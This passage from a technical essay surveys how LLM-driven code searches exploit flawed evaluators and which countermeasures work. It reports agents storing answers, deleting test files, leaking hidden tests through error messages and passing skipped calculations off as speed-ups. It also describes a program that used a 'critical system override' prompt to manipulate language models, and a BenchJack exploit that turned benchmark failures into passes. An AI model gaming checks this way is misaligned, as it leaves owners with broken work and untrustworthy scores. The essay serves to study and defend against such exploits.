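An evaluator that gives good work low scores can also push a search toward exploits. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that questioned three "guards" about which of three doors hid a $110 prize. The guards were cheap language models, each with its own rules about when to lie. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would always win if the guards followed their rules, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised that to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried manipulation, and its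 final program told the guard that a "critical system override" required it to answer truthfully. This earned the full $110 every time without solving the puzzle.

A program can also do extremely well on the cases used to score it and be unreliable on others. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematicians asked for a method that worked on square grids of any size but scored it only on grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all of those grids, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent. The contest question used a 2,025 by 2,025 grid, and 2,025 is 45², so the program would have answered it correctly.

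Surprising results sometimes come from researchers' mistakes rather than from exploits. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve couldn't rule out as large a region as the mathematicians expected. When the mathematicians looked at its polynomials, they found that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They turned the corrected bounds into two new conjectures, which another mathematician later proved.

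### Results from live systems

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A poor assignment can leave a machine with spare memory but no spare processor time, so that no other job fits on it. AlphaEvolve evolved a short rule for matching jobs to machines, scoring candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year, and according to Novikov and colleagues it recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average.

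The 0.7 per cent figure comes from live operation, so it doesn't depend on how realistic the simulator was. But Google measured it, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. The rule is simple enough for engineers to read, which makes it easier to debug and predict.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an important kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5 per cent of training time. A 1 per cent saving might have gone unnoticed in the *SpecBench* kernel tests, but it is worth a lot of money on training runs as large as Google's.

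A year later, Novikov and colleagues listed many more uses, including some by Google Cloud customers.

| Project | Reported gain | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less extra data written to storage per request | The effect on speed and cost |
| DeepConsensus, which corrects DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | Which samples the test covered |
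| Power-grid planning | A model finds workable solutions 88% of the time, up from 14% | How cheap the solutions are to run |
| FM Logistic, a logistics company | 10.4% more efficient routes, saving 15,000 km a year | How much of the company's traffic this covers |
| Klarna, a payments company | One AI model trains twice as fast, with better quality | How well tuned the original training code was |

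These are summaries in a company announcement, without the test procedures a reader would need to judge them. The FM Logistic figures do allow a rough check. If 10.4 per cent of the distance is 15,000 km, the routes total only about 145,000 km a year, which one or two long-distance lorries could cover. The saving may be real, but it seems to apply to a small operation. Google also has a product to sell, since AlphaEvolve has been generally available to its cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to the earlier announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

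### A kernel that was 150 times faster, then three times slower

The best-known embarrassment in this field also involved GPU kernels. In February 2025 Sakana AI, which later released ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for common machine-learning operations. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with that of a reference version and timed the kernel. Sakana AI reported that its kernels were often 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

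Outside programmers tested the published kernels almost immediately. One that was supposedly about 150 times faster than the standard version turned out to be about three times slower. It seemed to pass without doing the calculation by reading the correct answer from memory that the evaluator had just used for the reference version. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company tightened the evaluator and said it would revise its paper and results. Later in 2025 its researchers published robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

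It is also easy to mistime a kernel, even when its output is correct. The main program carries on as soon as it has launched the kernel on the graphics chip, so if the evaluator stops the clock without waiting for the kernel to finish, it measures only the launch.

Outsiders could find the problem within days because Sakana AI had published its code. A company that kept its kernels private could have gone on believing the speed-ups were real until it tried to use the kernels.

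### Schedulers and load balancers

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, argue that research on computer systems suits evolutionary search because solutions are easy to check reliably. Researchers can run a new scheduler on a typical workload, see whether it is faster and easily confirm that it schedules every task. Cheng and colleagues tried OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten problems of this kind, mostly in simulators. Most searches took a few hours and cost no more than a few tens of dollars.

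Their most striking result concerns language models made up of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given word. A load balancer assigns the experts to chips and sets how many copies of the busy ones to keep. OpenEvolve found a balancer that spreads the load as well as a proprietary one but runs 13 times faster. The speed-up applies to computing the arrangement, so the benefit to users depends on how often the arrangement has to change.

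Cheng and colleagues also repeated each search three times. The table shows the average results with GPT-5 on seven of the ten tasks. Each task has its own scale, and the human column shows the best earlier human result.

| Task | Better scores are | Human | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Higher | 2,725 | 4,239 | 3,753 | 4,090 |
| PRISM (placing models on servers) | Higher | 21.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
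| Cheap cloud machines, several regions | Lower | 92.3 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| Load balancing for experts | Higher | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Cheap cloud machines, one region | Lower | 101.7 | 112.7 | 99.1 | 107.2 |
| Cloudcast (copying data between regions) | Lower | 626 | 927 | 690 | 955 |
| Improving a team of AI agents | Higher | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.271 |

The systems clearly beat the human result on the first three tasks and lost on the last two. The load balancer's thirteenfold speed-up doesn't show in these averages, which are close to the human score. For the team of AI agents, the paper's summary lists a 7 per cent improvement, although all three averages are below the human score. It also gives the best saving on the one-region cloud task as 35 per cent in one place and 16 per cent in another, with an average of 7 per cent. An owner who runs a single search should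 expect a result closer to the averages than to the headline figures.

Two of the three clear wins, transaction scheduling and PRISM, are on tasks where Oved and colleagues found flawed evaluators. The scheduling evaluator did not check for dropped transactions, which is the kind of check Cheng and colleagues call straightforward. The scheduling gain may still be real, because the best valid scheduler in Oved and colleagues' audit scored higher than any of the averages here.

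One evolved load balancer gave zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts, so it can't be relied on to balance them, whatever its score.

### A memory saver that saved no memory

A language model keeps a store of intermediate results for every token in a prompt, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. Long prompts make the cache very large. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for rules for choosing which tokens to drop. The evaluator applied each rule and measured how well the model did on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that mostly involve finding information in long texts.

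In one run, a mutation removed the few characters of code that limited the selection to the top-ranked tokens, so the program kept every token. A model answers questions better with a full cache than with most of it missing, so the program scored very well while saving no memory. The evaluator had measured answer quality without checking cache size. Poudel and colleagues changed it to reject any program that kept the wrong number of tokens, listed a token twice or pointed to one that didn't exist. For rules that keep whole blocks of tokens, the exact number can vary slightly because of rounding.

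The project's benchmark also had a less obvious problem. It was much easier than the intended use, though no program had exploited it. Early searches scored rules for dropping only 12 per cent of the cache, and four rounds of work raised the score from 76.9 to 85.5. When the researchers tested the latest rule at other settings, it was about 20 points behind existing methods with 25 per cent of the cache removed, and about 40 points behind with 83 per cent.

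The researchers then moved the search to the harder setting and replaced the information the rules could use. Their new starting program scored about 91.2, and evolution raised the score to 91.4. The researchers therefore contributed nearly all of the last improvement themselves, although they had learned what to change from the failed searches.

The final rule did well in the conditions it was designed for. With 88 per cent of the cache removed, it scored 84.6 on one model, while the best existing method tested scored 69.2. It came first whenever at least 75 per cent of the cache was removed, on both models and at both text lengths. But it did worse on tasks that require understanding a long document, and the comparison left out several recent competitors.

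### Misuse detectors tested on harder data

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from a language model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Probes cost far less than using a second language model to check every request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave AlphaEvolve an existing design to start from and a score that combined false alarms with missed attacks.

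The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the validation data, which they used to choose probes. The validation data contained two kinds of short prompt, harmless ones and attacks. The test data had nine categories, including long prompts, conversations with several turns and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Only part of the gain on the validation data carried over to the test data. Even so, one of AlphaEvolve's designs beat the earlier designs on the test data, with an estimated probability above 95 per cent that the difference wasn't due to chance.

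The team trained its probes on short prompts partly because training on long ones would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results, and a search has to train a new probe for every candidate. It looked for designs that would work on long prompts after training on short ones. This work has since informed the probes Google uses in Gemini, but the researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

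Validation scores alone would have overstated what AlphaEvolve had achieved, but the design was still useful enough to keep.

### The same tricks before language models

In 2018 Lehman, Clune and colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories from researchers whose evolutionary programs had done something unexpected. Many of these programs, none of which used a language model, had found flaws in their evaluators.

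The collection includes experiments with GenProg, the program-repair system that often fixed bugs by deleting features. In one, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, the evaluator compared a program's output with the correct output in a stored file. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and output nothing, so the evaluator found no difference.

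Another search was for a system to stop aircraft as they land, and candidates scored higher for gentler braking forces. Some candidates applied a force so large that the simulator couldn't store the number and recorded it as zero. These candidates got perfect scores, although the force would have destroyed the aircraft.

The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population eventually sped up anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs that occurred only in the test environment, so he didn't remove them.

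Ofria's programs behaved differently under test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment, but they had no awareness of being tested. Mutation had produced some programs that happened to respond to the test's inputs, and the test removed the others. An owner therefore can't rule out such behaviour by using agents that have no wish to deceive.

### Similar tasks with different outcomes

Google and Sakana AI both evolved GPU kernels. Google reported the effect on a complete training run, which a kernel that skipped its calculation would probably have disrupted. Sakana AI measured its kernels running on their own and used a faulty check on their output. Borg's rule and the transaction schedulers both came from searches in simulators, but only Borg's rule has a published record of live use.

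The work of the four mathematicians offers the closest comparison, because they used the same search system throughout. AlphaEvolve set new records with step functions but produced nonsense with arbitrary functions and numerical integration. On the triangle problem, the result went from invalid to correct, and the only important change was in how the evaluator joined the points. These aren't controlled experiments, but they suggest that the evaluator deserves at least as much attention as the choice of search system.

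A complete check on the output shows whether a packing or a matrix formula is valid, and in mathematics that may be all the owner wants. But a scheduler also has to be fast on future workloads, and no check on its output can guarantee that. The first cache rules obeyed the size limit but still failed, because the benchmark didn't resemble how people would use them.

### The cases that nobody publishes

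Published cases overrepresent successes and spectacular failures, so they are a poor guide to how often these searches work. A company is likely to announce a search that saves it money, and a program that cheats in an amusing way makes a good story. Usually nobody has a reason to write about a search that runs for a week and finds nothing useful.

The few reports that cover a whole set of problems are more informative. In announcing AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues said it had matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in 20 per cent. These were problems the team considered suitable, with evaluators that could score a construction. Nobody has published a similar count for engineering projects, which would need to include the searches companies abandoned and the winning programs they later removed.

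## Which countermeasures have been tried, and how well they work

In most of the published cases, somebody noticed an impossible score and repaired the evaluator. A countermeasure also has to work when a bad program wins with a plausible score. Researchers have measured the effect of a few such countermeasures, but only engineers' advice supports the rest.

### Hidden tests

The most direct countermeasure is to run the winning program on hidden tests. Gallego (2026) did this in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, using 22 tasks to speed up kernels for an Apple graphics chip. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each spent 10 to 15 rounds rewriting the best kernel so far. A new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher on a few visible configurations, such as particular input sizes. In 53 of 65 searches, the final kernel was at least 5 per cent faster than the original. On a hidden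 configuration, 16 of those 53 kernels either lost this gain or gave wrong answers.

No model was told to cheat, but nine of the 16 kernels were fast only under conditions that the visible configurations shared. One by Opus 4.7 ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the visible configurations but 10 per cent slower than the original on the hidden one. All nine gave correct answers on the hidden configuration, so they would have passed a hidden test that checked only correctness. Two of the other seven kernels were legitimate improvements but showed no gain because the chip was already at its limit.

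Hidden tests must also be kept secret and be hard to guess. Three of the task descriptions named the hidden configuration by mistake, and in each case at least one model wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the names and repeated the searches, that code disappeared. On the hidden configuration, one GPT-5.5 kernel had run 2.3 times as fast as the original, while the kernel from the repeated search ran at 0.68 times the original speed. A model can still guess a hidden value if it is a standard one. Some hidden input sizes exposed overfitting only because they weren't powers of two, the sizes the models had prepared for.

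Information can also leak through the evaluator's replies. In the bin-packing searches by Peng and colleagues, a failed evaluation returned its error message to the model. In two runs, the model wrote programs that were meant to fail, so that the error message would contain values they had computed. In three other cases, agents tried and failed to reconstruct test sequences they could not read from the returned scores. The researchers restricted the feedback in later work.

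### Why each look uses up the tests

If the owner scores a winner on the hidden tests, dislikes the result and sends the agents back to work, that result influences the next winner, so the tests are no longer hidden. Gallego calculates how quickly this spoils a test set.

Each yes-or-no answer to the question "Is the new program better?" lets the search continue in one of two ways. Ten answers therefore allow up to 1,024 different outcomes, and the test set must be large enough that none of the possible programs looks much better than it is. Let B be the difference between the best and worst possible scores, N the number of independent test cases and k the number of yes-or-no answers revealed. With probability at least 1 − β, the final score exceeds the program's true average by no more than

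```
r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )
```

With ten answers, three test cases and 95 per cent confidence, r is 1.33B, which is more than the whole range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range takes about 530 test cases. If the evaluator returns exact numerical scores for every configuration, as Gallego's did, the same reduction takes about 67,000.

These are worst-case figures, and an ordinary search will usually inflate its score by less. But they show that the risk depends on how much information the search gets back, whether or not anyone means to exploit it. The reusable holdout slows the loss by controlling the replies, but it also needs far more than ten log files. Where new cases are easy to produce, the owner can make more. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* describes searches with 50 visible and 150 hidden cases per contest, instead of the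 five visible cases in the official session.

### A judge that reads the code

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared two ways of detecting cheating, hidden tests and a language model that reads each program and judges whether it cheats. The researchers used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. An agent had ten minutes in a folder that contained the problem, an empty solution file, the test script and the test cases with their answers, and it could edit all of them. For the hidden tests, the researchers held back 30 per cent of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

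Nine of the problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accept only one of several correct answers. The table shows the results on the other 145.

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Partial method | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Stored answers or altered tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
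| Deleted the test file after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A partial method might solve small inputs correctly and return a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but don't count it as reward hacking. The three agents cheated on 44, 33 and 22 per cent of the nine faulty problems.

The researchers tried several judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, which included 12 confirmed cases of cheating. On the sound problems, GPT-5 missed no cheating and raised one false alarm, and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. On the faulty problems, where what counts as cheating is often debatable, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised two false alarms.

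The hidden tests were less precise. Across all three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were cheats, three used partial methods and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's partial methods passed all the hidden tests. The judge caught nearly all the cheats, so the hidden tests added little.

This seems to conflict with *SpecBench* and with Gallego's kernels, where hidden tests exposed large gaps, because the studies count different things as failure. Gabor and colleagues were looking for cheating, so flagging a program that merely had a bug counted as a false alarm. *SpecBench* counts every failed hidden test, and many of its failures were systems that didn't cheat but whose features didn't work together. A judge looking for cheating would rightly pass such a system even though it doesn't work.

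The hidden tests in *EvilGenie* were a random sample of the original tests, so they resembled the visible ones. *SpecBench* and Gallego used hidden tests designed to differ from the visible ones. An owner who wants a working program needs tests of the second kind as well as a judge.

A judge can also miss faults that are hard to see in code. A text search would have flagged all of Gallego's kernels that contained an explicit special case. But one kernel ran 36 times as fast on the visible configurations and failed on the hidden configuration because a constant was wrong by 5 in about 8.6 billion.

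The *EvilGenie* results come from short contest programs, and people reviewed only 27 problems, all of which an automatic method had flagged, so a cheat that escaped every method would count as honest. Judges do worse on larger projects. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR's judge missed a sixth of the cheats on more complex tasks and flagged 4.6 per cent of honest runs. A judge with those error rates can't protect a large contest by itself. If 1,000 candidates include eight exploits and the judge's misses are independent, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one exploit gets through, and the owner also loses about 46 honest programs.

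### Review before a candidate becomes a parent

A check at the end of an evolutionary search comes too late to stop new candidates from being derived from an exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that checks candidates during the search. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reviews its code. If the agent judges the candidate to be an exploit, the candidate can't become a parent.

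The test was to pack 26 circles into a square, with 40 million tokens per run and two runs per setting. In half the settings, the agents could also search a database of past attempts.

| Model | Database | Review | Candidates per run | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | n/a | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
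| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 742 | n/a | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | n/a | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | n/a | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |

Review never raised the best valid score. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model, but their figures show a tie in one setting and a lower score in the other. Runs with review also produced 3 to 25 per cent fewer candidates, because the reviewer used part of the same token budget. With only two runs per setting, the small differences in score may be due to chance.

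Review made the result easier to trust. Without it, the stronger model's top score was over 10 billion, which is impossible for circles in a unit square. The researchers recovered the valid results by discarding every score above 3, which requires knowing roughly what scores are possible. With review, the top-scoring program was valid without this filtering.

The runs without review still found excellent packings, even though programs with exploits could become parents. Vesper keeps five islands and takes 30 per cent of parents from the lower four fifths of the ranking, which may have helped lines of programs without exploits survive.

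It takes less work to examine only the programs that would set a new record, as Oved and colleagues did in their audit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related practice in training a coding model. Its developers ran each patch in a separate environment, and a judge then examined only the submissions that had passed the tests. Submissions the judge identified as successful hacks earned no reward. The report gives no measurement of how much this helped.

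### Limits on what candidates may change

The owner can also prevent candidates from editing critical code. Cheng and colleagues saw more exploits, and subtler ones, when models could rewrite a whole file than when they could edit only marked passages. On PRISM, one rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. On Cloudcast, another left out part of the data, which cut the cost by 90 per cent. The researchers recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They don't report how often exploits occurred with each type of editing.

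One drawback of limiting edits is that models that return lists of edits may repeat themselves more. Limiting edits also can't stop an exploit that fits inside the permitted code. The transaction scheduler exploit only required returning a list that was too short, and the empty-output compressor doesn't modify the evaluator.

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) let candidates change anything, but the evaluator replaces the critical parts with its own versions at run time. The task is to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The evaluator supplies the training data, the validation data, the length of the validation texts, the loss function, which measures the model's prediction errors, and the masks that stop the model from reading ahead. A search of about 900 programs reduced the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds.

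Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up rules out discovering a better loss function. They didn't repeat the search without the protections, so we don't know how many exploits the protections prevented.

### Completeness checks and penalties

Several exploits left out part of the work, and checking for the missing part prevents them. After the load balancer ignored 97 per cent of the experts, Cheng and colleagues required at least one copy of every expert. Such a check is exact and takes little compute, but it catches only omissions that someone has thought to check for.

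Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve customers, lists more general precautions. The evaluator should reject code that calls certain risky functions and confirm that the code outside the marked blocks hasn't changed. It should run each program twice on the same input to check that the output is the same, and treat a program that finishes in microseconds as suspect. The owner should keep the scoring code where the model can't see it, use fixed random seeds and test the winners on held-out data.

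Google Cloud gives no test results for these precautions, and some are easy to get around. A lookup table like the one Codex submitted as a compiler gives the same output every time, so requiring consistent output would not rule it out. Fixed seeds make scores reproducible, but they also repeat the same test cases every round, so the search can overfit to them.

The page also advises owners to raise the penalty if AlphaEvolve ignores a constraint. In the compressor contest, suppose the evaluator adds a penalty to the total for each file that a program fails to restore. The empty-output program scores 10 megabytes if the penalty is 1 megabyte per file and 50 if it is 5, and either score still beats the skilful program's 61. Rejecting the program outright avoids having to guess a large enough penalty.

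However, discarding failed programs can waste good ideas, and Cheng and colleagues recommend giving such programs a low score instead. In one of their searches, a model repaired a program that had timed out after 600 seconds. The repaired version ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program in that search. A system can keep failed programs for repair and still prevent invalid ones from winning if it never ranks a failed program above a valid one.

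Google Cloud also suggests stating in the task description that solutions which break a constraint are invalid. But a model can obey such a rule and still defeat its purpose, as Gallego's results show. One task banned hard-coding certain settings, so the winning kernel read them at run time and then switched to code written for the expected values.

### Attacking the evaluator first

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to attack a benchmark before anyone relies on it. The agent maps how the evaluator works and searches it for eight kinds of flaw. It then writes an exploit that must get the highest possible score without solving any task and must use only what an ordinary agent could see and do.

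BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed only a nine-line configuration file that changed every test result to a pass. This worked because the evaluator restored the official test files before running them but left in place other files the agent had created.

A second agent then repaired the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10 per cent on all four and zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Several of the others had a basic design problem, such as running the agent's code in the same process as the evaluator, where it can often bypass any check the benchmark's owner adds.

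A rate of zero means only that this particular attacker found no more hacks. It doesn't show that honest work still passes, since an evaluator that rejects everything would also have a rate of zero. BenchJack looks for ways to score without doing the task, so it wouldn't detect that ten log files are too few.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. One of the simplest checks is to submit an empty answer to every task and investigate any task where that answer earns points. This check would have exposed the flaw in the compressor contest before any agent started.

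### Agreement between independent programs

When the owner has inputs but no correct outputs, they can run several independently written programs on the same input and compare the results. If each of three programs is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together on only about 0.03 per cent. But if a fifth of each program's errors fall on inputs where all three give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong on at least 0.2 per cent of inputs, nearly seven times as often.

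In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Each version was run on the same million random inputs. Most were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, even when they work alone.

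Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Programs from a single evolutionary search are even less independent, because they may share an ancestor's code. Agents in a team may also agree only because one copied another, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

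When a task has only one right answer, disagreement between programs is more informative than agreement, because it proves that at least one of them is wrong. But two good compressors can produce different compressed files, so the log company should compare the restored files with the originals.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover all inputs, whereas tests cover a limited number. For the compressor, the theorem would be that compressing and then decompressing any file gives back the original. A computer-checked proof would rule out the program that loses the last block and the one that drops fractions of a second.

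Proving code correct works well for compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated C programs and found errors in every one. Most of the code in one of these compilers, CompCert, had been proved correct, and the errors they found in it were in the parts the proof didn't cover.

A proof guarantees only what its theorem states. A program that copies its input unchanged satisfies the compressor theorem, although it saves no space. A program that contains copies of the ten benchmark files and copies every other input unchanged also satisfies it. The theorem doesn't cover speed or memory use, so the owner would have to specify any limits on them separately.

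A proof also depends on its assumptions. Gallego used Lean to check 46 theorems about reusing test sets and stated two standard inequalities as assumptions. That is normal practice, but readers need to know which statements the computer didn't check. Errors can also come from the grader around the proof checker, where a flaw let the DeepMind agents' false proofs pass. A sound grader keeps its own copy of the theorem, checks the proof against that copy and rejects any new assumptions.

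### Secure design or means of dispute

Wang and colleagues believe designers can secure evaluators by isolating them from the start, but *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that after each repair, gaming tends to appear in some respect that nobody was monitoring. The search also has an advantage over the evaluator's owner, because it can make thousands of attempts and needs only one flaw, while the owner has to fix them all.

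If some exploits will always get through, a team of agents needs a way to challenge an accepted program and a way to remove it. The DeepMind agents had neither, so their objections to the false proofs had no effect.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) makes a related case for letting agents report a broken test. Sandboxes and monitors have to restrain agents whose abilities are growing, whereas a reporting channel uses those abilities. The evidence is mixed. In *ImpossibleBench*, telling agents to report flawed tests worked much better on contest questions than on larger projects, and in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, many agents cheated even though they could have reported the faulty test.

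A reporting channel needs a person or system with the power to act on reports. That person or system should be outside the contest, because agents competing for a score would have a reason to accuse a rival's valid program. Removing exploits probably matters more than threatening the agents that write them. An agent whose session ends after one round has little to lose, but deleting an exploit, the programs derived from it and any notes about it stops other agents from using it.

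BenchJack's results suggest that the choice between the two views depends on the evaluator. Secure design should come first, and may be enough, when the evaluator can run separately and check the output completely, as with circle packing. But when the score stands in for something harder to measure, such as how a scheduler will behave next year, even a secure evaluator can reward the wrong program, and the owner needs a way to reverse the evaluator's decisions.

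### An acceptance procedure for the compressor

The log company could combine these measures as follows.

1. **Requirements.** Every program must restore every file exactly, including empty and damaged ones, within fixed limits on time and memory. The score is the size of the compressed files plus the size of the program itself.
2. **Data.** The ten original logs serve as the benchmark. A second set of ten is for choosing among finalists. The ten newest logs, some from servers that appear in neither of the other sets, stay hidden.
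3. **Isolation.** A candidate compresses the logs in one sandbox. The evaluator copies only the compressed files to a second sandbox, which has no network access and no originals, and runs the decompressor there. Code that the candidate can't reach compares the restored files with the originals.
4. **Attack.** Before the search, the owner submits an empty-output program, one that loses the last block and one that drops fractions of a second. The evaluator must reject all three and accept an ordinary compressor at 80 megabytes. An agent then looks for other exploits, and the owner repairs the evaluator until it finds none.
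5. **Search.** Before a program with a new best score can become a parent, the evaluator runs it again in a fresh sandbox and a second model reads its code. Agents can report suspected flaws to an engineer. If a report is right, the engineer pauses the search, repairs the evaluator, re-scores the archive and deletes the exploit from the shared notes.
6. **Choice.** The owner scores the best few programs from different lines of descent on the second set and picks one.
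7. **Verdict.** The owner runs that program once on the hidden logs, having decided beforehand that it must score below 70 megabytes. If it fails, the agents don't learn the score, and the owner collects new logs before trying again.
8. **Trial.** For a month, the new compressor runs alongside the old one. The company keeps the original logs and checks every restored file against them, while an engineer reviews the code for maintainability.

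The table applies the procedure to the four submissions from the original contest, again with made-up figures. The program that fits the ten files has a 15-megabyte dictionary, and the skilful and lucky programs are negligibly small.

| Candidate | Original score | Benchmark, new rules | Second set | Hidden logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 61.0 MB | 61.0 MB | 61.1 MB | 61.2 MB, accepted |
| Luck | 60.7 MB | 60.7 MB | 61.8 MB | Not run |
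| Fitting the ten files | 48 MB | 63 MB | 81 MB | Not run |
| Missing check | 0 MB | Rejected | Not run | Not run |

Counting the program's size removes most of the reward for storing answers, because the stored data adds to the total. Testing on the second set shows that the dictionary is useless on other logs. Ten files are too few to reliably distinguish the skilful program from the lucky one, which is only 0.7 megabytes behind on the second set. Picking the wrong one would make the owner's compressed logs about 1 per cent larger.
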